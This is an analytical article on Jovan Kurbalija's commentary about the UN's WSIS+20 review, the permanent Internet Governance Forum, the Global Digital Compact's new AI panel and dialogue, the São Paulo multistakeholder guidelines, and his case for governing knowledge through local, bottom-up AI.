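# Jovan Kurbalija on the WSIS+20 review and AI's place in digital governance

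## The World Summit, the Internet Governance Forum and the UN's new AI bodies

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a United Nations summit on how the internet was affecting societies and who should govern it. It met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The name now also covers the follow-up process, which the UN General Assembly reviews every ten years. The latest review, WSIS+20, ended on 17 December 2025. Jovan Kurbalija is a former diplomat who directs DiploFoundation, which trains diplomats and follows digital policy. Between 2024 and 2026, he commented on the WSIS process and on what its institutions and its practice of open participation could offer to the governance of artificial intelligence. His comments assume readers already know much of the institutional history.

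### What governments agreed in Geneva and Tunis

In Geneva, governments agreed on principles and a Plan of Action. The core of the plan is eleven action lines, the policy areas under which countries and UN agencies carry out the summit's commitments. They include infrastructure, access to information, skills, security, media and ethics, and one line is split into eight applications such as e-health and e-agriculture. An annex to WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005) paired each line with UN bodies that might steer it, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) for infrastructure and security and UNESCO for media. In *Twenty Years On*, Payne and McDonald (2026) call the lines technologically neutral, which probably helps explain why governments could keep them for two decades without a line for AI. Both work for Global Partners Digital, a group that coordinated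 civil-society lobbying on the review. They were surprised to find that UN agencies had worked all that time without a roadmap of targets and metrics.

According to ITU (2012), the Geneva summit did not settle disputes over how to finance digital development in poorer countries and how to govern the internet. The United States, together with ICANN, the American organisation that coordinates domain names, controlled the system that turns web addresses into locations on the network, and many governments wanted a say in it. The UN Secretary-General appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance, whose 40 members came from governments, companies and civil society and, by the UN's account, met four times between November 2004 and June 2005. In its report, the group treated a forum for discussion and the oversight of public policy as separate functions.

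That separation made a deal possible. According to CircleID's *From Tunis new Internet Governance Forum*, the US and ICANN kept control of the domain name system for the time being, and the argument moved to a new UN forum. APC, a network of civil-society groups that reported from the talks, wrote that the forum would address broad policy questions, while a separate process of cooperation would deal with names, numbers and the root zone file, the master list at the top of the domain name system. This second process, called "enhanced cooperation", was meant to let all governments act on an equal footing in international internet policy, but it has produced very little since.

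The forum became the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which first met in Athens in 2006. Its mandate in the Tunis Agenda lists twelve tasks, including discussing public policy, connecting bodies that work on overlapping questions, and identifying new issues. It may also make recommendations "where appropriate". But governments gave it no oversight function and no part in running the internet, and described it as a neutral, non-duplicative and non-binding process. BTW Media's *The Tunis Agenda's Paragraph 72 and the Forum That Could Not Decide* defends these limits as a deliberate design that protects the competence of existing institutions and keeps the forum open, since nobody has to fight over who may speak at a meeting that cannot bind anyone. That is a fair reading of the text, but APC's reporting also points to Washington's strategic interest in keeping its oversight of the domain name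 system, which made a forum with authority over that system unlikely.

### Multistakeholder governance and its rival

The IGF is the best-known UN example of multistakeholder governance, in which companies, civil society, technical experts and academics take part in policy-making alongside governments. The Tunis Agenda likewise defined internet governance as the work of governments, the private sector and civil society "in their respective roles". Most of the later dispute has been over that phrase. The agenda also describes policy authority over the internet as the sovereign right of states, while describing the private sector and civil society as having an "important role".

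In a negotiation among governments alone, diplomats go through a text line by line, each state has formally equal standing, and a few determined objectors can block consensus. Other groups may send comments but do not take part in the negotiation. The case for including them rests largely on their knowledge. In December 2025 the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the internet's development, told the General Assembly that experts from governments, universities, business, civil society and engineering had together built and maintained the network. At the same meeting, Iran's delegate said that open participation must not undermine the central role of governments, and that somebody has to define what large technology companies owe to users and national regulators. This account of Iran's statement comes from the UN's *General Assembly* (2025) transcript, which was produced by speech-recognition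 software and is not an official record. Iran's second point is valid whatever one thinks of its politics, because opening a forum to everyone does not by itself make a powerful company accountable.

### The second track: the Global Digital Compact and two AI bodies

On 22 September 2024, at the Summit of the Future in New York, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future. One of its annexes was the Global Digital Compact (GDC), an agreement on digital cooperation with its own follow-up and a high-level review in 2027. In the GDC, governments decided to set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Eleven months later, they agreed on the details and adopted the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which established both bodies and limited them to non-military AI.

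The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 seats for experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General recommends candidates after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not serve, and candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel's main product is an annual report that draws together existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. Under the panel's terms of reference, the report should be relevant to policy but not prescribe it.

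The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the panel's political counterpart, a yearly meeting of up to two days where the panel presents its report. IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance* recorded that UN member states formally launched it on 25 September 2025. The first full session followed in Geneva in July 2026. Governments and other participants share a plenary, as they do at the IGF. The Dialogue differs in that the co-chairs of its second session, planned for New York in 2027, are to hold consultations among governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. Other participants can contribute, but only states will decide what is agreed.

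| Body | Founded | Who takes part | What it may do | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Governance Forum | Mandate of November 2005; first meeting 2006 | Governments, companies, civil society, technical experts, academics; no fixed membership | Discuss internet policy and, where appropriate, recommend | Permanent since December 2025 |
| Scientific Panel on AI | 26 August 2025 | 40 independent experts | Assess evidence; no policy prescriptions | Assembly may reconsider its terms in the 2027 GDC review |
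| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | 26 August 2025 | Governments and other stakeholders | Discuss cooperation and share practice; co-chairs summarise | Assembly may reconsider its terms in the 2027 GDC review |

### How the WSIS+20 review reached a text

Governments were reviewing WSIS while they set up the AI bodies. The Assembly fixed the review's procedure in March 2025, and two co-facilitators were appointed in April, according to Afnic, the registry for France's internet domain. They were Kenya's UN ambassador, Ekitela Lokaale, and Albania's, Suela Janina. CircleID's *WSIS+20*, by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor at Aarhus and former ICANN board member, gives the most detailed account of what followed. He supports the multistakeholder approach, which matters more for his judgments than for his chronology.

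The co-facilitators published an Elements Paper in June 2025, and participants discussed it at that month's IGF in Norway and at the WSIS Forum in Geneva in July. The *WSIS+20 Zero Draft* (2025), from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA), followed at the end of August and drew more than 100 written comments. *WSIS+20 Rev1* (2025), published on 7 November, and *WSIS+20 Rev2* (2025), published on 3 December, addressed these comments. The process was fairly open up to this point.

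On 9 December the governments met in a basement room at UN headquarters without the other groups. Even members of the informal sounding board, which the co-facilitators had set up to link the two sides, could not sit in as silent observers. Within two days most of the 127 paragraphs were in brackets, the diplomatic mark for contested text. The co-facilitators then circulated *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025), dated 11 December, under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless somebody objects by a deadline. A handful of governments objected to 55 paragraphs, and the US announced that it could not support the document. *WSIS+20 Rev4* (2025), dated 13 December, failed too. The president of the General Assembly put together a final compromise overnight and presented it on 16 December, the morning the ministerial meeting opened.

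At least one passage changed in these last days. In the Rev2 preamble, governments were still "reaffirming" the GDC by name. In the final preamble, they welcome the holding of the summit that adopted the Pact for the Future "and its annexes", and the GDC's name appears only further down.

### What the resolution decided

The UN General Assembly adopted the *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173, by consensus on 17 December. Its clearest decision, in paragraph 99, makes the IGF a permanent UN forum with a secretariat in DESA. Until then, the forum had operated under mandates that the Assembly renewed in 2010 and 2015. According to Kleinwächter, nobody in the final talks opposed making it permanent.

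Funding was harder to settle. The Assembly asked for "appropriate staffing and resources" and invited the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding during its eightieth session, which ran to early September 2026. Before the vote, UN officials told delegates that the IGF provisions would cost about $1.4 million, including six posts, and that carrying them out would depend on whether the UN had the money. Payne and McDonald report that within weeks the US withdrew from 66 international bodies, including DESA, the department that houses the IGF secretariat, and they expect this to affect funding.

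The most difficult argument about the IGF was over a separate track for governments. Some states wanted one, partly as a late response to the promise of enhanced cooperation made in Tunis. Others feared it would change the forum's character, although CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* points out that parliamentarians and other groups already have their own tracks. CADE is a civil-society project led by DiploFoundation. Under the compromise, the IGF is to work on a dialogue among governments "with the participation of all stakeholders", wording that each side can interpret in its own way.

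The Assembly also kept the action lines, asked for roadmaps with possible targets by 2027, called for coherence with the GDC, and set the next overall review for 2035. Developing countries got an internal UN task force under ITU, which will study financing gaps and report in 2027.

Payne and McDonald call the internet-governance result a defensive success because it blocked a move towards purely intergovernmental control, but they say it did little about the internet's growing fragmentation. Kleinwächter is more positive, counting 51 references to stakeholders and the multistakeholder approach in the outcome document, against 22 in the Tunis Agenda. This shows little more than the wording governments will now accept, and Kleinwächter himself complains that many of them support the idea only in words.

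### Who objected, and to what

Governments adopted the WSIS text by consensus, which meant only that none of them called for a vote. The US came closest to calling for one. Its delegate objected to giving legitimacy to "international governance of the internet", to every reference to the GDC and the Scientific Panel, to a planned UN fellowship on AI, and to language on climate, gender and disinformation. Argentina also distanced itself from the GDC. The text still included the second track, including the AI bodies, despite the stated opposition of the US, which has the largest AI companies.

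Developing countries had nearly the opposite complaint. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted weak commitments on finance, a diluted role for governments in the IGF and the absence of "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that richer countries should carry more of the burden. India also regretted that last omission and wanted clearer recognition of the primary role of states. Iran protested that the IGF, which should have complemented enhanced cooperation, had become a substitute for it. The group, India, Iran and Israel all criticised the secrecy of the final days.

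Other reservations had less to do with institutions:

- Russia rejected paragraphs on information integrity and a wider digital role for the UN human rights office, and Iran dissociated itself from the human rights section.
- Saudi Arabia and Iran rejected wording on gender-based violence and reproductive health, which Nigeria said it would interpret under its own laws.
- Israel objected to a reference to foreign occupation, and Ukraine to a paragraph against unilateral economic measures, because it regards sanctions as legitimate.

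### Kurbalija's part in these institutions

Kurbalija helped build some of what he now comments on. In 1992 he set up a unit on information technology and diplomacy at an academy in Malta, which became DiploFoundation in 2002, according to the author's note in his book *An Introduction to Internet Governance*. He also heads the Geneva Internet Platform, a centre for digital-policy discussion that he established, according to CERN's speaker page *Jovan Kurbalija*.

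Kurbalija sat on the Working Group on Internet Governance in 2004–2005, advised the chairman of the IGF from 2006 to 2010, and in 2013–2014 served on a committee for NETmundial, a conference on internet governance held in São Paulo. The College of Europe and the Indonesian Ministry of Foreign Affairs both list these posts, but their wording is so close to his biography on Digital Watch's *Jovan Kurbalija* page, which his own organisation publishes, that they are probably not independent confirmation. His last UN role is better documented. A UN press release names him as an ex officio member of the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which the Secretary-General set up in 2018 under Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Intellectual Property Watch's *UN launches high level panel digital cooperation led Melinda Gates Jack Ma* (2018) gives his title as executive director of the panel's secretariat,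 a post he shared with Amandeep Singh Gill.

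## The São Paulo guidelines of 2024 and the problem of parallel forums

The worry about having too many digital forums is older than the UN's AI bodies. In 2019 the UN panel whose secretariat Kurbalija helped lead already wanted to reduce "policy inflation" by bringing scattered discussions together, but its members could not agree on how to do it. The UN High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation's *Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation* therefore contains three models for further consultation. One relied on self-organised networks that would write voluntary norms. Another borrowed from the way countries manage shared spaces such as the sea, with separate working tracks and a yearly meeting. IGF Plus, the model closest to existing arrangements, would have extended the Internet Governance Forum and given it several new parts:

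- An Advisory Group, based on the IGF's existing one, would prepare the annual meeting and choose a few issues to concentrate on each year.
- A Cooperation Accelerator would connect institutions and coalitions already working on the same issue.
- A Policy Incubator would examine suspected gaps in regulation. If existing rules could not fill a gap, it would form a group to draft proposals for governments and other bodies with the power to decide.
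- An Observatory and Help Desk would follow trends and direct requests for help, for example with drafting a law, to the right organisation.
- A trust fund would collect contributions from governments, companies and others.

The incubator was probably the most useful idea, because it would have linked a forum limited to discussion with bodies that can act, without giving the forum binding powers.

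IGF Plus was the panel's proposal, not Kurbalija's personal position, and he has claimed only a related idea as his own. In January 2025 he recalled suggesting, while at the panel, that the IGF host a help desk where a country could get help from several kinds of experts with a problem such as child safety or AI. In his view, the idea was "completely diluted" into bureaucratic help desks.

### What the guidelines ask of a policy process

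NETmundial+10 met in São Paulo on 29 and 30 April 2024, ten years after the first NETmundial conference. More than 700 people took part in person or online, and organisers collected 154 written contributions beforehand. The non-binding statement, NETmundial+10 (2024), reaffirmed ten principles from 2014 and added the São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines, which were meant to put those principles into practice.

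Thirteen of the guidelines are general. Organisers should, for example, take account of differences in power, respect participants' languages, have a way to settle conflicts, work with other forums to avoid duplication, and aim for practical results. Twelve more describe the steps of a process:

1. Define the issue, considering the perspectives of everyone it affects.
2. Identify the people and groups concerned.
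3. Involve them throughout, for instance with consultations and workshops.
4. Publish full information about the process and its aims.
5. Make sure that marginalised groups can take part on fair terms.
6. Hold an open discussion.
7. Draft an outcome and consult the wider community on it.
8. Revise the draft, and explain how and why the comments changed it or did not.
9. Make decisions together with all the relevant groups.
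10. Submit the result to the wider community, with some means of reacting if it goes against that community's interests.
11. Arrange for the decision to take effect and hold participants to their commitments.
12. Monitor the results and adapt.

The hardest requirements are to explain what happened to people's comments and to give outsiders a way to contest the result. Negotiations among governments usually do neither. The participants wanted governments to learn from the guidelines too, and asked governments to publish timelines and document dissenting views. They also hoped the guidelines would expose processes that are multistakeholder in name only, and proposed that the IGF look after the guidelines.

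In *The WSIS+20 Review*, Betancourt and Esterhuysen saw the review as a chance to use the guidelines. The review followed them fairly well until the closed talks of December 2025, when joint decision-making would have mattered most.

Even a process that followed every step could produce a bad policy. In discussing the São Paulo statement, EFF, an American digital-rights group, argued that inclusive participation does not by itself validate an outcome and that some issues do not need global regulation.

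### Why Kurbalija welcomed them

Within about a week, Kurbalija's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024) gave four reasons for welcoming the result. A shorter version dated 5 May, CircleID's *São Paulo Multistakeholder Guidelines* (2024), repeated most of them.

He first argued that there is no need to choose between multilateral governance, meaning negotiation among governments, and multistakeholder governance, because governments can negotiate and still let others contribute. He thought the statement bridged the two by giving each group its own role, building on the Tunis Agenda's phrase "respective roles". This reading is generous, because although the participants kept the phrase, they wanted it interpreted flexibly, warned against excluding anyone because of an "outdated categorization", and admitted that the division of roles was still contentious.

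His second reason was the attention to power. If trillion-dollar companies and marginalised communities sit at the same table and nobody addresses the imbalance, he wrote, the results can be "superficial at best and manipulative at worst". The first guideline supports his point, since it requires organisers to give participants the information, resources and skills they need. But the participants did not say who would pay for this.

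Kurbalija also wanted the IGF to produce policy recommendations, as its mandate has allowed since 2005. He accepted the common criticism that the forum produces much discussion but little action, which hurts small countries most because they cannot afford to attend meetings that do not address their problems. The IGF had avoided recommendations for fear that negotiating them would stifle open discussion. He thought AI could remove this risk by tracing each submission through successive drafts and checking texts against documents such as the UN Charter.

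Software of this kind could make it much easier to explain what happened to participants' comments, but it probably would not solve the problem that worried the IGF. People become guarded in a negotiation because they have positions to defend, and a perfect record of who proposed what might make them more guarded.

His last reason was the growing number of AI initiatives. After ChatGPT appeared, people proposed AI versions of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's climate panel and the CERN physics laboratory, and Kurbalija put the number of initiatives and proposals on AI and ethics at over 1,000. He called this "governance inflation" and argued that each new forum reduces the value of the others and takes up the time of small countries' limited staff. He suggested a "Bauhaus test", after the design principle that form follows function. Before creating a body, governments should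 ask what function it would serve and whether an existing body already serves it. He added that new bodies cannot make up for a lack of political will.

The test is sensible, but Kurbalija overstated how much the São Paulo statement supports him. He wrote that it mentions duplication seven times, but "duplication" appears three times and "duplicative" once. He also left out the participants' view that parallel initiatives can help by covering a range of approaches. They wanted better coordination more than fewer initiatives.

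Kurbalija called the guidelines a useful compass for the talks on the GDC and AI and for the WSIS+20 review. The participants in São Paulo had asked the GDC's negotiators not to create new structures where existing ones could do the work, proposed the IGF as the place to monitor the compact, and wanted the IGF renewed for at least ten years. Less than five months after the meeting, governments decided to create two new AI bodies. They eventually went further on the IGF's renewal than the participants had asked.

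CircleID's *NETmundial+10 Inspiration for Multistakeholder Digital Governance* (2024) also reported Kurbalija's praise for the participants, who he said had ended the confusion between "internet" and "digital" by using the phrase "internet governance and digital policy". By June 2025, however, he was saying that the confusion was "on the steroids".

### His forecast for 2025

In his annual forecast on 8 January 2025, Kurbalija compared WSIS to a marathon and the GDC to a sprint that a sleepy field had needed (transcript in Digital Watch, 2025). He said the two now had to converge: "I think it is not good if we have parallel systems." He saw the WSIS consultations as a chance to simplify things, especially for small and developing countries. He stressed that the opinions were his own, because DiploFoundation takes no position on policy.

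He expected a few points to decide the review, above all the IGF's future role. Whether the forum would produce outputs such as recommendations would be "make or break" for many of these countries. Their diplomats had told him that they did not care about the dispute between multilateral and multistakeholder governance and just needed a place to go. One from a small country said he had been one of 4,000 people at the IGF in Riyadh, but was one of 193 in Geneva or New York. His remark makes it harder to argue for running more policy through the IGF, since an open meeting dilutes the formal equality that small states have at the UN.

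The prediction was only partly right. The IGF's role was a central dispute, but governments made the forum permanent without requiring recommendations. In its resolution, the UN General Assembly asked for continued work towards "more substantive outcomes" and called on UN bodies to take the IGF's results into account. Developing countries' main complaints were not about recommendations.

Kurbalija wanted governments to regulate the uses of AI rather than its algorithms. He described four layers of AI: hardware, data and knowledge, algorithms, and applications. The internet had done well, he argued, because governments regulated what people did with it and regulated its technical standards only lightly. In the same way, whoever runs an AI activity should be responsible for its benefits and risks. If an army uses AI-equipped drones, for example, the existing laws of war apply.

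This works best where someone clearly controls the use. It works less well where a fault arises in training and spreads to thousands of users who cannot inspect the model, unless developers are also liable for what they release. Kurbalija acknowledged that his view was controversial, given the large industry that checks algorithms. He also expected attention to keep moving from the risk of human extinction towards effects on jobs, education and the media. He based this on a count of media mentions and an analysis of policy documents, which can show what people are discussing but not how dangerous AI is.

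Kurbalija has said little on record about where AI governance should take place. When a participant said that many states wanted the two new UN bodies to be purely intergovernmental, he replied that AI needs outside expertise but that including outsiders takes "utmost care". He agreed that New York has a more multilateral atmosphere than Geneva but did not propose how to divide the work between the two cities.

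In Digital Watch's *Book launch* (2025), recorded that June, Kurbalija said he had kept "internet governance" as the title of his textbook, though a branding specialist wanted "AI governance", because most digital issues still reach people through the internet's protocols. (The transcript wrongly attributes part of this answer to the moderator.) He seems to regard AI as part of the IGF's field, but he was explaining his choice of book title rather than proposing a mandate for the IGF.

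### Existing bodies or a separate AI dialogue

In March 2025 the Costa Rican and Spanish diplomats leading the talks on the UN's AI bodies published a first draft of the bodies' terms. It provided for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance separate from the IGF. On a mailing list about the WSIS+20 review, Hosein Badran said he did not see where the money for a new forum would come from, and Nicolás Fiumarelli asked how it would differ from the IGF's own Policy Network on AI (Badran and Fiumarelli, 2025, *Zero Draft for the GDC Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue on AI*). Fiumarelli also noted that few arrangements outside the IGF secure real participation from civil society and poorer countries. In June the network was drawing up an action plan to make the IGF a central platform for discussing AI governance, according to Nisar, Zunair and colleagues (2025) in *IGF 2025 Global AI Governance*.

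UN officials were more concerned about efficiency. At a July session transcribed in Digital Watch's *Bridging Visions* (2025), Ekitela Lokaale, Kenya's co-facilitator, wanted to avoid duplication when the UN was under pressure to remove it. Angel González Sanz, secretary of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), which follows up WSIS for the UN, reported "clear consensus" in its consultations that GDC commitments should use WSIS mechanisms. The CSTD is one of those mechanisms, so this was not a neutral finding, but the consultations had run for two years and included governments as well as other groups.

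DiploFoundation's newsletter made a similar point. Digital Watch's *IGF Daily Summary for Thursday, 26 June 2025* (2025) described "no enthusiasm for new bodies and forums" during the UN's crisis. The wording is the organisation's, not Kurbalija's.

The burden on small delegations is a good argument for using existing bodies, though one of Kurbalija's suggestions weakens it a little. In his January forecast, he said that with AI-written meeting reports, a mission of three diplomats in Geneva could follow events about as well as a mission of a hundred. The reports would help those three diplomats keep up, but they would still have to choose which meetings to attend, and they would have little influence on negotiations they missed.

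The case for a separate dialogue was partly that it would carry more political weight. The March draft included a segment for heads of state and government, and the IGF was not designed to convene them for their own talks. A dedicated meeting could also give the Scientific Panel's evidence a political audience. Even the IGF's defenders conceded that it had a reputation for producing few results. The governments that negotiated the terms under Costa Rica and Spain, and adopted them in August 2025, supported the dialogue. They explained their position publicly in less detail than the critics did, so their reasons have to be inferred largely from the design of the two bodies.

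By the Bauhaus test, the Scientific Panel looks justified, because neither the IGF nor the WSIS Forum had a standing group of appointed experts to assess the evidence on AI. The Dialogue is harder to justify. Badran pointed out that an earlier paper from the same talks had made the Dialogue's output non-binding, so it would not fix the IGF's lack of decisions. The Dialogue's main advantage is that governments may take a meeting more seriously when they control its conclusions. The negotiators partly answered the cost objection by scheduling the Dialogue alongside existing UN conferences.

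Rivalry inside the UN may also have played a part. Internet Governance Project's *Backgrounder WSIS and the UN Institutional Landscape* (2025) claims that the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which supports the GDC, saw WSIS as competition, while admitting that the office did not say so openly. ODET's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, said the GDC relied on existing mechanisms, according to the machine-written summary of the July session. Geography made the tension worse. CircleID's *Internet Governance Outlook 2025* contrasts the Geneva-based WSIS process with the UN's development goals, which are run from New York, and says the two cities have different cultures.

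Some people preferred to rename the IGF. Jorge Cancio, a Swiss official, suggested "Digital Governance Forum", because the IGF's mandate already covered all aspects of digital governance. A correspondent in *Thoughts on WSIS+20 elements paper* (2025) objected that the definition of internet governance agreed in Tunis was already broad. On either view, the IGF could discuss AI without a new mandate.

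### How the resolution treated AI and the GDC

The WSIS+20 resolution's section on AI takes up four of its 127 paragraphs. In it the Assembly "notes" the approaches to AI governance in the GDC and the creation of the Scientific Panel, and welcomes the start of the Global Dialogue. In diplomatic language, to "note" something commits governments to very little. AI also comes up in passages on jobs, energy use and open-source technology, but the AI section gives no task to the IGF. The section on the forum mentions "emerging technologies" instead.

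Most of the practical content concerns skills and resources in developing countries. The Assembly encouraged partnerships to widen access to training, open models, data and computing power. It also asked the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map existing training programmes, fill the gaps (partly through a fellowship for government officials) and report to the first Global Dialogue in 2026. The reporting requirement tied a WSIS task to a GDC body. CADE reports that some members feared these measures would duplicate existing work. This was a fair concern, and the mapping exercise at least addressed it.

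For coordination with the GDC, the Assembly relied on shared plans and reports:

| Who | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|
| UN Group on the Information Society, a coordinating group of UN agencies | Write a joint roadmap for WSIS and the GDC | CSTD session in 2026 |
| Agencies in charge of the action lines | Write roadmaps that link each line to GDC commitments and the UN's development goals | CSTD session in 2027 |
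| CSTD, the IGF and the action-line agencies | Contribute to the review of the GDC | High-level meeting in 2027 |

The joint roadmap was the proposal González Sanz had described in July. It builds on a table in which the coordinating group had already matched the GDC's commitments to WSIS bodies and activities. The Assembly also "took note" of the São Paulo guidelines as a contribution to internet governance, but did not require anyone to follow them.

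Kurbalija had hoped for convergence, and he got some of it. Governments spoke of avoiding "wasteful duplication of resources and decision-making processes", but they merged no forums and kept separate reviews for the GDC and WSIS. They also left some overlap in who coordinates the work. The UN Group on the Information Society, with a secretariat at ITU in Geneva, is to coordinate the UN's digital policies and programmes, while ODET is to facilitate coordination on digital cooperation across the UN system. The Assembly expects ODET to work closely with existing mechanisms, but did not settle who decides if ODET and the Group disagree.

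## The 2025 Internet Governance Forum: his case for governing knowledge as well as data

At the IGF in Lillestrøm, Norway, on 25 June 2025, Kurbalija argued that governments should discuss knowledge as well as data. He said that AI is about knowledge but UN negotiators now talked only about data, and that a few companies could end up controlling what everyone else knows.

He spoke on a panel with Melinda Claybaugh, director of privacy policy at Meta, Jhalak Kakkar, who runs the Centre for Communication Governance in New Delhi, and Mlindi Mashologu, a senior official in South Africa's communications ministry. Digital Watch's *Main Session 2* (2025) contains a transcript and a machine-written summary. The transcript is more reliable, because the summary credits one of Kakkar's main arguments to Claybaugh, whose name it also gets wrong. The transcript has mistakes too, such as "UAE" where the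 speakers meant the EU.

### From nuclear agency to commodity

Kurbalija began with the first reactions to ChatGPT. People had wanted to regulate it, ban it, or set up something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, and he called these "knee-jerk reactions". In 2024 he had criticised such proposals for adding to the many existing institutions. He now also objected that the technology itself had changed.

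He pointed as evidence to how easy AI had become to obtain. He had heard the day before that China had 434 large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. DiploFoundation's record for building an AI agent, a program that uses such a model to carry out tasks, was four minutes and 34 seconds. He therefore called AI an "affordable commodity", no longer reserved for a few people in a laboratory, and thought the debate about risk was shifting as a result.

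He did not explain why this counts against a nuclear-style agency. His reasoning was probably that inspectors can monitor a limited number of nuclear sites and a scarce material, while nobody can inspect every organisation that downloads a model. This is a strong argument against licensing AI in general, but a much weaker one against an agency that would supervise only the most powerful systems, because most of those 434 models were presumably much less powerful than that.

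His claim about building an agent in five minutes also needs qualifying. In Digital Watch's *Predictions* (2026), the transcript of his January 2026 forecast, Kurbalija said that a good agent takes at least two months. As a new example of AI as a commodity, he said that Apple had slowed work on its own language model because thousands already existed. He cited no statement from Apple, and a company may also slow such work because it has fallen behind.

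### Who keeps the knowledge

If models are cheap and plentiful, what people put into them becomes more valuable by comparison. Kurbalija asked who should own the knowledge the panel was producing as it talked: the participants, the IGF, their organisations, or "somebody else". In the internet's early days anyone could build a service, but only a few companies ended up doing so, and he feared the same would happen again.

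In January he distinguished data, which he called "just ingredients", from knowledge, which includes the insights and reflections that people develop from it. His example was an AI tool that summarises an online meeting and so captures the participants' thinking. The distinction is useful because data-protection law mostly covers information about identifiable people. A foreign ministry's analysis of a negotiation might contain almost no personal data, yet the ministry would strongly want to keep it confidential.

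His answer is bottom-up AI, which people and institutions run and control locally. He expected small language models to run on an organisation's own servers and soon on phones. In his view, knowledge stays with its owner unless the local model sends information back to a central system. A model that does so passes the owner's knowledge to somebody else, much as a fitness tracker passes on health readings.

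DiploFoundation is his main example. By his account, it runs small models on its own servers and develops its own AI, which was reporting from the Lillestrøm session. He thinks such a system can extend the organisation's courses and training without the huge data centres that large companies are building. He had also studied his own writing over Christmas, found that he used three to four thousand words and about 30 ways of framing an issue, and concluded that a small model would be enough for him.

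That exercise doesn't show much, because a person with a modest vocabulary may still want help with an unfamiliar law or a difficult calculation, where a larger model is often better. DiploFoundation itself is also not fully independent. Kurbalija estimated that it had close to 500 API connections, which let one program use another. He mentioned them as a security weakness, since organisations use them to reach services like ChatGPT and DeepSeek, but they also show how hard it is to keep everything local. A small ministry with two IT staff will probably find it harder than an organisation that specialises in this. DiploFoundation also teaches a course on building AI agents, so Kurbalija was recommending an approach that his organisation promotes.

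### Knowledge and data in the UN texts

Kurbalija also wanted the language of governance to change. He told the panel that "knowledge" had been the key term in the Geneva and Tunis documents, with data mentioned "here and there". Twenty years later, he said, knowledge had been "completely cleaned" from the GDC and the WSIS documents, which mentioned only data. He hoped the WSIS+20 review would correct this.

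A word count supports the first half of his claim better than the second. The counts below include headings and annexes but exclude "acknowledge" and "database".

| Text | "Knowledge" | "Data" |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Declaration of Principles, 2003 | 18 | 1 |
| Tunis Agenda, 2005 | 12 | 4 |
| WSIS+20 resolution, 2025, first 75 of 127 paragraphs | 5 | 9 |

The contrast is clearest in the *Declaration of Principles* (2003) from the World Summit on the Information Society in Geneva. The declaration gives access to knowledge its own heading and ends with the hope of "a true knowledge society". Its only reference to data is about protecting it, along with privacy. The Tunis Agenda still uses "knowledge" three times as often as "data", but calling it the key term there overstates its importance. Most of the text is about finance, internet governance and follow-up, and it mentions knowledge mainly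 in passing, as something people should be able to access or share.

One of the five objectives in the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is to advance "responsible, equitable and interoperable data governance approaches", and none of the five mentions knowledge. That fits Kurbalija's complaint about emphasis, though the word may still appear elsewhere in the text.

The final WSIS+20 resolution, adopted six months after he spoke, is a test of his hope. The UN General Assembly kept the word "knowledge", and the resolution's first paragraph repeats Geneva's vision of a society where everyone can "create, access, utilize and share information and knowledge", but the balance shifted towards "data". Some of the nine uses of "data" have little to do with his argument, since they refer to data centres, data traffic and the collection of figures on electronic waste. Others concern data protection,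 privacy and open data, which are policy subjects in their own right. "Knowledge" appears mostly in inherited phrases or in passages on skills and training.

In Geneva, governments wanted knowledge to spread, and they called for fewer barriers to information, a rich public domain, open-access science and awareness of open-source software. Kurbalija worries that knowledge spreads too easily into systems that other people own. The Geneva text comes closest to his concern where it says that public-domain information should be "protected from misappropriation". The original documents did not settle his question, so putting the word "knowledge" back into UN documents would not settle it either. The resolution's section on AI addresses a different problem, dealing mainly with skills and resources for developing countries.

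Peter Bruck also noticed the change of vocabulary. He chairs the World Summit Award, a volunteer-run scheme that has recognised digital projects since the original summit. In the scheme's comments on the review's Zero Draft, *Civil Society Feedback to WSIS+20 Review* (September 2025), he complained that the draft never mentioned the "knowledge society" and called this a "fatal flaw" given the speed of AI. He argued that an information society puts technology at the centre, while a knowledge society centres on people and their ability to reason. He wanted the preamble and the introduction to include the idea of a knowledge society.

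Bruck also objected that the draft ignored the power of a handful of technology companies, which he accused of disregarding copyright when they train AI models. His first objection had little effect, since the final introduction still describes an "information society". On the second, the UN General Assembly recognised a need to "tackle concentrations of technological capacity and market power", but it named no companies and set no rule.

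Guilherme Canela, the UNESCO director who co-moderated the panel, said that many people still download the organisation's 2005 report on knowledge societies. Kurbalija praised the report but replied that UNESCO had "backpedaled", and that data was more prominent in its later recommendation on AI ethics.

### Attribution, bias and movable weights

Kunle Olorundare, president of the Internet Society's Nigerian chapter, asked Kurbalija about bias in the data that people collect for AI. Kurbalija answered that knowledge should carry attribution. He said people throw what they know into an "AI Bermuda Triangle", where it disappears. He said DiploFoundation had tested large systems by giving them very specific knowledge and found that it was "taken, repackaged". He gave no details of the method, so the account is anecdotal and doesn't show how often this happens.

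Attribution would matter most for communities whose knowledge is oral or little published, and Kurbalija mentioned African examples. It is technically difficult because training blends many sources together, so a model usually cannot trace an answer back to a particular document it was trained on. A system that looks up a document before answering can cite it, which makes attribution easier in the kind of local system he recommends than in the large models he is worried about.

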